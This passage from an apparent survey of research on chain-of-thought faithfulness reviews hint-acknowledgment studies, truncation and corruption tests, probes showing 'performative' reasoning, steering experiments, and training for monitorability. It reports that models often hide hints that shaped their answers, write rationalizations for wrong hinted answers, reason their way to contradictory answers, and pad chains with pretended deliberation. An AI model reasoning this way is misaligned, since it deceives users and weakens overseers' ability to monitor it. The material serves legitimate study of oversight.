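The trace shows where the 0.8 came from, but not whether the final 4 depended on it. The model may have multiplied 0.8 by 5, or it may have copied the 4 from the user's message. Changing the written 0.8 to 0.6 and letting the model continue would help distinguish these two cases.

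Working backwards is sometimes acceptable. In another trace, the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line ending in "habit". Bachmann and Nagarajan had doubted that next-token training would teach a model to plan a story. Here the model did choose an ending and write towards it, although a rhyme is a much smaller task than a story and the planned words appeared in only about half of the poems. Poets can work this way too, because a poem isn't supposed to show how its rhymes were found. It is a fault in the cosine example because the chain of thought is presented as the calculation that produced the 4.

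### How often models mention a hint

Turpin and colleagues started measuring this kind of influence in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or an authority's opinion, to favour certain answers. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured options, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

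In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The basic measure was

mention rate = (switches to the hinted option where the chain mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

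The rate of mentioning the hint was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the troubling kind of hint, it was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

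Another experiment rewarded the model during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow these hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the question is what increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish.

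Young repeated the main test on 12 models whose weights are public, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint. In these runs, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged some kinds of hint less often than others. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion, and 35.5% when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own earlier one.

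These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. When the hint was a user's opinion, some of these methods agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance. Scoring differences of this size are too small to explain the 50-point spread between models in Young's own test, so the models probably do differ. Young found that training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

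A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answers they wrote for the user. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that an answer summarises the thinking and leaves most of it out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will often not learn about the hint.

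Whether a hint is helpful also seems to affect whether the model acknowledges it. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. When a hint is correct, the model can often find a sound argument for the answer, with no obvious need to mention the hint. A wrong hint conflicts with the model's other reasoning, so there is a conflict to discuss in the chain of thought.

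### Hints too easy to need written reasoning

A low mention rate shows that chains often omit an influence on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that critics have concluded too much from these omissions. According to the paper, the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, and a chain that omits it may be incomplete rather than false. The test can also wrongly pass a chain that mentions a hint the model didn't use.

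Calling a chain "incomplete" is fair if the model recalls the right answer after a hint and gives the real reasons for it. The cosine chain is worse, because it presents a number derived from the user's answer as the value of a cosine.

A related objection is that easy hints need no written reasoning. Discussing *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a model can use such a hint within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Schemes that take many dependent steps would be harder to keep out of the chain of thought. Anthropic lists among the study's limitations that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought.

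METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that guessing would rarely work, and kept only problems that a model had failed all ten times it tried. If the model then solved one after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

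METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a code change that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. To see which clues needed written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve the clues on their own, without a chain of thought. It classed a clue as trivial if the model put at least 99% probability on the right solution, and as requiring a chain of thought if the model put at most 1% on it. The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

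METR scored the chains by two standards. The strict one requires the chain to mention the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a chain that shows every major step in working out the clue, even if it never says there was one. For example, a chain that claims the numbers came from a dream, then does the right calculation with them, meets only the relaxed standard. Models did not reliably meet the strict standard even on complex clues, but METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs where the model needed a chain to work out the clue.

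It also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the solver's output, but not the prompt, and asked it to judge whether the solver had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used clues and 96.2% of those that didn't. When the clue was trivial, it still identified about 99% of the runs that used one, although the chains of thought often didn't mention such clues.

This is good evidence that a chain can be informative without being complete. But the detection figure may not carry over to other tasks, because a chain that fails to solve a hard problem and then produces the right number is suspicious in itself, while a biased opinion on a medical question may not be. False alarms would also be a problem if misuse were rare, since these rates would produce about 38 false alarms for each real case if only one run in a thousand used a clue.

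With an ordinary prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that made models use them reliably. That prompt may also have made the models more open about using the clues. METR tried to counter this with prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and reports that its results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

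The hint tests check whether something outside the chain influenced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests whether the chain itself did. It cuts some chains short, and in an error test it replaces one sentence with a mistaken version and lets the model write the rest. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

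The table shows results for a 175-billion-parameter model from 2023. The last two columns give the average share of answers that changed after the cut or the error.

| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
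| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Removing the whole chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three easiest tasks. The model didn't always rely more on the chain in tasks where the chain improved accuracy more. On LogiQA, for example, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

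In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that such tests check whether the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. A chain can be faithful without meeting this condition. On an easy question, a model may work out the answer internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so. Removing that account would not change the answer.

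The order isn't sufficient either. The chain could hide a message, for instance in its choice of words, so that the answer depends on the text but not on the argument a reader sees. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested for this by paraphrasing the chains, and accuracy stayed about the same. At least in that model, the benefit didn't seem to come from the exact wording.

Nostalgebraist objects that the error test can penalise a model for being right. Suppose someone asks you which language people speak in Paris, takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets you finish the sentence. If you say "French", you are unfaithful to your reasoning by the test's standard, even though you never held that reasoning and would have to say something false to pass.

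This objection is strong when the model already knows the answer, as it probably did on ARC Easy. It is weaker for AQuA, where the model was right only 28% of the time without a chain. It also applies less to the hint experiments, because the model writes the whole chain itself. Nostalgebraist originally described Turpin and colleagues' work as another test of the same causal order, but later withdrew that description and kept the overall conclusion.

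*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines the two kinds of test by planting a fragment in the model's own thinking. The fragment is an instruction to leave out something the answer would normally include, such as Einstein, along with a reason. In one version the reason is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, and in an extreme version it is a hatred of humans. The researchers found that the fragments affected the outputs but the models didn't disclose that influence. The Paris objection applies here too, since the model didn't write the fragment and may have no reason to treat it as its own.

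### Contradictory answers without a hint

These tests all plant something in the prompt or the chain. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead looked for rationalization in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. The answers should differ, so a model that argues for "no" both times must be wrong once.

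In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. It answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, correctly reasoning from the hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the second question 126 times out of 200. In one of those chains of thought, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense.

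Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs about little-known items and sampled ten chains for each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that group of questions, such as those comparing the lengths of books, leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5% from an even split.
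- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Model | Thinking | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 7.42% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 4.50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 1.84% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | no | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens | yes | 0.25% |
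| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens | yes | 0.04% |

Thinking models mostly did better, but QwQ-32B did worse than several non-thinking models, and GPT-4o matched DeepSeek R1. Caution also partly explains some of the lowest scores. With the smaller thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the larger budget. With the larger budget, it sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" on questions it had declined to answer with the smaller one.

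The rates measure contradictions, which aren't the same as rationalizations. A model that leans towards "no" and then justifies it will be right whenever the answer is "no", and the test won't count that chain. So the true rate of rationalization could be higher.

It could also be lower, because Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. If a model recalls a film's release date as 1994 for one wording and 1997 for the other, its two chains contradict each other, but each may accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. But they also point out that in some pairs the facts stayed constant for one wording and varied for the other in whatever direction supported the same answer. They could also partly predict the model's leaning from its activations before the chain began, and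 Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report similar early signs when a prompt contains a hint.

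## Answers already settled before the reasoning is written

Arcuschin and colleagues found early leanings toward an answer in a model's activations, which suggests that the question alone can sometimes settle the answer before the model writes its first step, even without a hint. The chain of thought then still meets the requirement to depend only on earlier text, but its steps may follow from the answer, which may not depend on them.

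### Reading an answer before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as the final answer, from a model's activations. A more direct method is to cut the chain short and force the model to answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They also had a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the chain so far and name the option the text had reached, or reply "N/A" if it hadn't reached one.

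The probe and the forced answer show whether the model could already answer the question, and the text monitor shows whether its written reasoning has disclosed that answer. When the probe and the forced answer are right long before the monitor is, the model is writing as if it were undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

Ordinary probes, which use the activations at a single token, did little better than chance. In a long chain, the information about the answer is at different tokens in different responses. The researchers therefore used a probe that learns which tokens to attend to and combines their activations. They trained it on chains cut off at random points.

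A probe that reads the activations before the first reasoning step can't reliably predict the final answer if the question alone doesn't determine it. Every run on the same question starts from the same activations, and the runs diverge only once the model starts sampling tokens at random. If the model answers B in 70 runs out of 100 and C in the other 30, the sampled tokens decided between them. The probe makes the same prediction every time, so it can be right in at most 70 of those runs.

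### Recall questions and multi-step questions

MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond questions often take several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the chain, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

One MMLU-Redux question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

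Boppana and colleagues quantified the difference by comparing how steeply accuracy rose along the chain for the monitor and for each of the other two methods. A value near zero means that accuracy rose at nearly the same rate for the monitor and the method compared with it.

| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
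| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored much lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones, but GPT-OSS's score on the hard questions was still more than half its score on the easy ones. The measure also compares only slopes, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin would score zero. Even DeepSeek-R1's result on GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't show that its text included everything the model had worked out.

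Model size also mattered. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the full DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable almost immediately, while a version distilled into 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and its answer became readable mostly in the second half of the chain. A question that one model can answer from memory may require another model to reason.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that training explains the extra text. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for right answers, which encourages the models to stay on topic and avoid obvious falsehoods, but doesn't encourage them to be brief or to indicate that they already have the answer.

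### Second thoughts and early stops

DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered less often when its answer seemed settled from the start, which suggests that its chain of thought is not pure performance. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 2.0 marked steps per 100 steps of reasoning, compared with 4.5 in the rest.

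The paper's abstract describes these turns as occurring almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief, but a twofold difference is much weaker than that, and confident responses still contained some of them. In individual cases, a turn can closely match a change in the probe's prediction. When asked what a line of Python 3 would print, DeepSeek-R1 first settled on the answer for Python 2, then identified the version at step 38 and corrected itself. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

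Across many responses, written reconsiderations did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider in writing before the shift, which would fit a model that changes its mind because of what it wrote. These patterns changed substantially with different window sizes and thresholds. The evidence supports a link between uncertainty and backtracking over a whole response, but doesn't show that a particular "wait" marks a change of mind.

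A developer can also end the chain as soon as the probe's confidence passes a threshold. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The figures differ in their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, where stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, each with 97% of the original accuracy. The probe supplies the answer in these tests, so the model never has to state one.

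The savings show that much of the text was unnecessary for getting the answer, but the model may still have used it, for example in a check that confirmed the answer it already had.

### Pushing a decision the other way

Researchers can test whether an early signal influences a model's behavior by changing that signal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a search engine or a music player, or to reply without one. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, in which some requests have a suitable tool and others don't.

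A simple probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Given a random request that led to a tool call and a random one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time in all four combinations of model and test, and more than 95% of the time in three. This rate dropped soon after the reasoning began and returned to nearly 100% by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its decision or the early prediction may have been wrong.

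The researchers then changed the signal by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They took the average activations before requests that led to a tool call, μ₊, and before requests that didn't, μ₋, and added a multiple of the difference:

new activations = old activations + α × (μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes towards calling a tool and a negative α away from it. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, out of 100 requests per case.

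| Model and test | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, thinking off | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, thinking off | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. When the researchers steered the model with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, no decisions flipped, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect.

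In one request, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it couldn't play music and said so. With steering, it began with the same observations, but then suggested that the user might want the volume set, and set it to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that chains of thought often justified the new decision in this way instead of resisting it. Steering also made the chains longer in most settings.

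These experiments show that the direction affects the decision, but they are weaker evidence that the decision came before the reasoning. The researchers took the direction from activations before the chain, but they kept adding it while the model wrote the chain and made its choice. A cleaner test would steer the model only while it read the request. The steering was also strong. Setting α to 1 would move the average request without a tool call to the average for requests with one, and the highest setting was 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL.

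Steering flipped Qwen3-4B's choice more often when the model wrote a chain than when thinking was turned off, which suggests that the written steps affected the choice. If the choice were final before the chain began, writing the chain should make little difference to the flip rate. A steered step containing an argument for a tool call becomes part of the prefix and can influence later steps. The flip rate may also have been higher simply because the steering had more tokens to act on.

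An earlier steering experiment on Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, offers a way to separate two routes from an early answer to the final one. Researchers asked the model to judge whether sentences about sport were plausible and steered it towards the wrong judgement. GPT-4 then checked whether the premises in its chain of thought were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

In 34 of 69 chains, the conclusion didn't follow from the premises. For example, the model stated that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, but still found it plausible that he threw one in the Super Bowl. Here the model seems to have reached its answer without using the chain. In another 31, the conclusion followed from false premises. The model correctly called De'Aaron Fox a basketball player, then claimed that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. Here the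 early answer seems to have shaped the steps.

Steering might instead have corrupted the model's beliefs, so the chain could faithfully report reasoning from false beliefs. That explanation works best for steering towards "implausible", where denying almost any fact is enough. To make an implausible sentence plausible, the model has to invent a falsehood that links a particular athlete to a particular action. Gemma did this with many different sports, which is hard to explain by general confusion about facts.

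### Arithmetic worked out on the page

The opposite result comes from problems that need a calculation. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models small systems of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and asked for A. Three worked examples showed the models how to write out the chain:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

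All the values are single digits, and the models got nearly every answer right. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer on 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training problems. The table shows, for some of the models, the best accuracy any probe reached before and after the chain began.

| Model | A, before | A, during the chain | B, before | B, during the chain |
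|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 100 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.8 | 100 | 67.4 | 100 |
| Yi1.5-34B | 22.4 | 100 | 37.4 | 100 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 26.0 | 100 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.8 | 93.2 | 33.2 | 95.4 |

Probes for five of the nine models had exactly the same accuracy for A before the chain, 17.8%, which suggests the probes had learned little beyond which digit is most common. The intermediate value B was partly readable, since it takes only one addition, but A became readable only a few tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers added an equation irrelevant to the answer, no probe could read its value more than 44% of the time, so the models apparently didn't work it out in full.

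Kudo and colleagues then tested what the answer depended on by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a second problem, whose answer is 7, and store its activations.
2. Run it on the first problem, whose answer is 6, keeping the written chain fixed.
3. Replace the activations for one equation, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from the second problem.
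4. Check whether the model now answers 7.

Patching the chain of thought could change the answer, but patching the equations in the question had little effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, the important activations were in the equation the model was writing or in the latest one that stated a value it needed. After it wrote B = 5, it used that 5 for the next step and didn't go back to the question.

This is direct evidence that the answer used the steps, but weaker evidence about where the steps came from. Kudo and colleagues did not address whether the model's state before the chain shaped the chain, and the fixed format left only one natural way to write it. The chain also ends at "A = 1 + 5, A =", and getting 6 from that is easier than solving the whole problem again.

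### How difficulty could reconcile the results

Kudo and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early when a task doesn't need a chain of thought. The Gemma experiments support this within a single model. Probes could predict Gemma's answer before the first reasoning step when the task was to judge whether a sports sentence was plausible, which takes a fact or two. The probes did poorly on a logical deduction task, where the model has to combine several statements.

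Difficulty here depends on how much a particular model can compute before it writes, so it doesn't always match what people find hard. An obscure historical term may be easy for a model with 671 billion parameters, while a model with seven billion may be unable to do two single-digit additions before writing. Deciding whether a volume control can play a song also seems to be easy.

Differences between the probes could account for some of the disagreement. Kudo and colleagues used simple probes on single tokens, the type that failed for Boppana and colleagues. Such probes can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. This matters less for the arithmetic problems, because they all have the same layout and each position had its own probe. The patching results, which don't rely on probes, also support the same conclusion.

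A successful probe, by contrast, shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may never use that information, or may treat it as a first guess that later steps can overturn. A strong classifier may also work out part of the answer itself, by combining facts that the model hadn't yet combined. A forced answer avoids this last problem because the model produces it. But it may be a guess that the model makes only because it was interrupted, so it doesn't show that the answer was already settled.

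Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, let the model carry on from each point instead of stopping it. They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model ends up with the correct answer if it continues from there:

potential(z up to t) = P(final answer is correct | x, z up to t)

They estimated the potential at each point by sampling 128 continuations from there. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its runs and the potential jumps to 90% after one step, that step got the model past a difficulty where most attempts fail.

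The analysis covered only AIME 2024 problems that a model sometimes got wrong. Between 36% and 62% of the correct chains, depending on the model, contained such a jump. Only 15% to 45% rose steadily, and many included sharp drops where the model followed a bad idea. The question can't have settled the outcome here, because some runs on the same question succeed and others fail.

If the potential stays flat during a step, the step may be padding, or it may be a long multiplication that the model always gets right but can't leave out. The multiplication doesn't raise the chance of success, because every continuation would have included it anyway. Forcing the model to answer before the step would distinguish the two cases, since a model that hasn't done the multiplication probably won't have the product.

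Some correct chains had a potential near zero until the very end. They made up 20% of correct chains for Qwen2.5-1.5B and none for Qwen3-32B. Bachmann and colleagues link this pattern almost entirely to lucky guesses, which are sometimes described as guesses in the model's output. In these chains the answer was neither settled in advance nor worked out in the steps.

### Training a model to stop when it has the answer

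Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to train performative reasoning away. They force an answer after every step and call the first step at which it is correct the commitment point, c. In a chain of T steps, the share written after commitment is

(T − c) / (T − 1)

A ten-step chain that yields the correct answer after step 4 therefore has a share of 6/9, or 67%.

Forcing an answer at every step is slow, so they used these labels to train a probe that recognises late steps from the original model's activations. They then trained a copy of that model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They ran each new chain through the original model and scored it with the probe. If the average score was too high, the chain received no reward, even if its answer was correct. Neither the original model nor the probe changed during training.

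The table compares this with ordinary GRPO. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of chains that the probe flagged as performative or, for tool use, the average percentage of planning blocks in a chain that it flagged. The other columns give accuracy in percent. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Test | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, with filter | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with filter |
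|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Tool use | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |

Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11% to 100%, but flagged chains fell only from three out of 500 to none on GSM8K, and from eight to four on MMLU-Redux. Only LiveCodeBench provides clear evidence of a large effect. Accuracy there was three points lower with the filter at the end of training, although the best score during training, under a different sampling method, was 37% with the filter and 30% without it. Each condition had only one training run.

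The probe that produced the flags also shaped the training, so the models might have learned to satisfy the probe. To check, Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 judge 100 LiveCodeBench chains from each model without access to the scores. It rated 73% as faithful with the filter and 49% without. Penalising length directly gave shorter chains but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so the filter's effect was not just to shorten the chains. Among the heavily flagged chains from ordinary GRPO, 72% restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", compared with none with the filter.

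A weakness of the definition of commitment is that it uses the first correct forced answer, even if the model guessed it. On a four-option question, a guess is right a quarter of the time. If the model guesses right after step 1 and then works the problem out properly, the labels count all that work as performance. They also count a useful check as performance if it comes after the first correct answer.

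Even with perfect labels, this training would teach a model to write less reasoning without making it reach its answer any later. A model that already has the answer before step 1 can satisfy the filter by writing almost nothing. That is less misleading than pretended deliberation, but it gives a reader less to examine.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward chains of thought for being informative about the model's output, measured by the mutual information between the two. Their method needs no labels or monitor. They first tried it on three models whose chains had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed them. Monitoring improved in all three. In models with ordinary chains, the method made the chain more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

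Peng and colleagues treated a similar quantity as a warning sign, because a chain that reveals the reply may come from a writer who has already seen it. The two views are compatible, since Bakker and Anwar want a reader to be able to predict what the model will do, wherever the steps came from. But a chain that states an already settled answer in its first line is also highly informative about the output, so their reward doesn't favour a model that works the answer out as it writes.

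### What models can do without writing

The more a model can compute before its first token, the more questions it can settle in advance. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text, has lower perplexity. Some architectural changes also help.

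Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If b is the average number of bits of surprise per token, then

perplexity = 2^b

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a b of 3 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction is central to progress in AI generally, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. Perplexity therefore tracks both general progress and how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

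*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a forum post by draganover, collects evidence that the correlation is strong and persists after further training. The post adds that architecture can increase the ability further, and cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times for each token. Such a model can take more internal steps before it has to write anything.

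The set of questions that need a chain will therefore change as models improve. The models in the arithmetic experiments date from 2024, and a current model might well work out A = 6 before it writes its first equation.

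## Whether correct, checkable steps show how the answer was reached

A model that works out A = 6 before it writes anything can write every equation correctly afterwards. A reader who checks the equations learns that 6 is right, but not whether the model needed them to get there. It can be hard to tell whether a chain of thought in ordinary language is even correct, so the cleanest experiments use steps with an exact meaning.

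### Search records that a program can check

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training text contained a maze, a record of a search through it and the path that the search found. The searches came from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of open squares, which it has found but not yet explored, and gives each one a score:

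f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each step, the algorithm closes the open square with the lowest score and creates entries for that square's free neighbours.

Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The record closes (1, 3), with g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3, and may then create (1, 4), with g = 1 and h = 2. If the next line closes (2, 4), the record is invalid, because no earlier line created that square.

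A checking program replays the record line by line. It rejects the record if any step enters a wall, creates a square that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a square that isn't open. The record must also close the goal, and the path it leads to must match the model's answer. A valid record therefore guarantees a correct path, though not necessarily the shortest one. The model can also give a correct path with an invalid record.

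The models had about 380 million parameters, which started at random values, so no earlier training could affect how the models used the records. One model learned from 500,000 mazes without loops and another from 500,000 mazes that could contain them. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained two more models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Finally, they trained all four further with GRPO.

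The table gives the percentage of correct paths on new mazes of the same type, and the percentage of those paths that came with a valid record.

| Training data | Correct paths | Valid records | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid records after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, matching records | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| No loops, swapped records | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Loops possible, matching records | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
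| Loops possible, swapped records | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

A model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of mazes without loops. Writing a record first helped a lot, but a record of the wrong maze helped just as much. GRPO made every model more accurate without making the records more reliable, and in one model the share of valid records fell by nearly half.

Nearly 98% of the first model's correct paths had a valid record, so Valmeekam and colleagues overstate the case for that model when they describe a pronounced lack of correlation between correct answers and valid records. The link was weaker on harder mazes, where a reader would most want to rely on the record. In a separate test with 50,000 training mazes, 87.9% of correct paths had valid records when the searches were about as long as those in training, but only 51.8% did when the searches were much longer.

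Swapping only some of the records gave worse results than swapping none or all of them. The researchers infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Partial swapping may do worse because a model can learn either to use the records or to ignore them, and a mixture makes both strategies unreliable.

Irrelevant records may help because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. Lee and colleagues' addition models also learned from random intermediate steps. At test time, a model trained on swapped records still writes each line from the prefix alone, so its records meet the earlier-text requirement but show nothing about how it found the path.

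### From mazes to large models

These experiments show that irrelevant intermediate text can help a transformer and that training for right answers need not make the text more accurate, but they don't show that large pretrained models work this way. The maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were trained only on mazes, so they could learn what "close" means only from the training records. A large model has learned from ordinary text how statements relate to each other, and it can apply this when it processes its own chain of thought. Kudo and colleagues found that, in simple arithmetic, pretrained models did use the values they had written.

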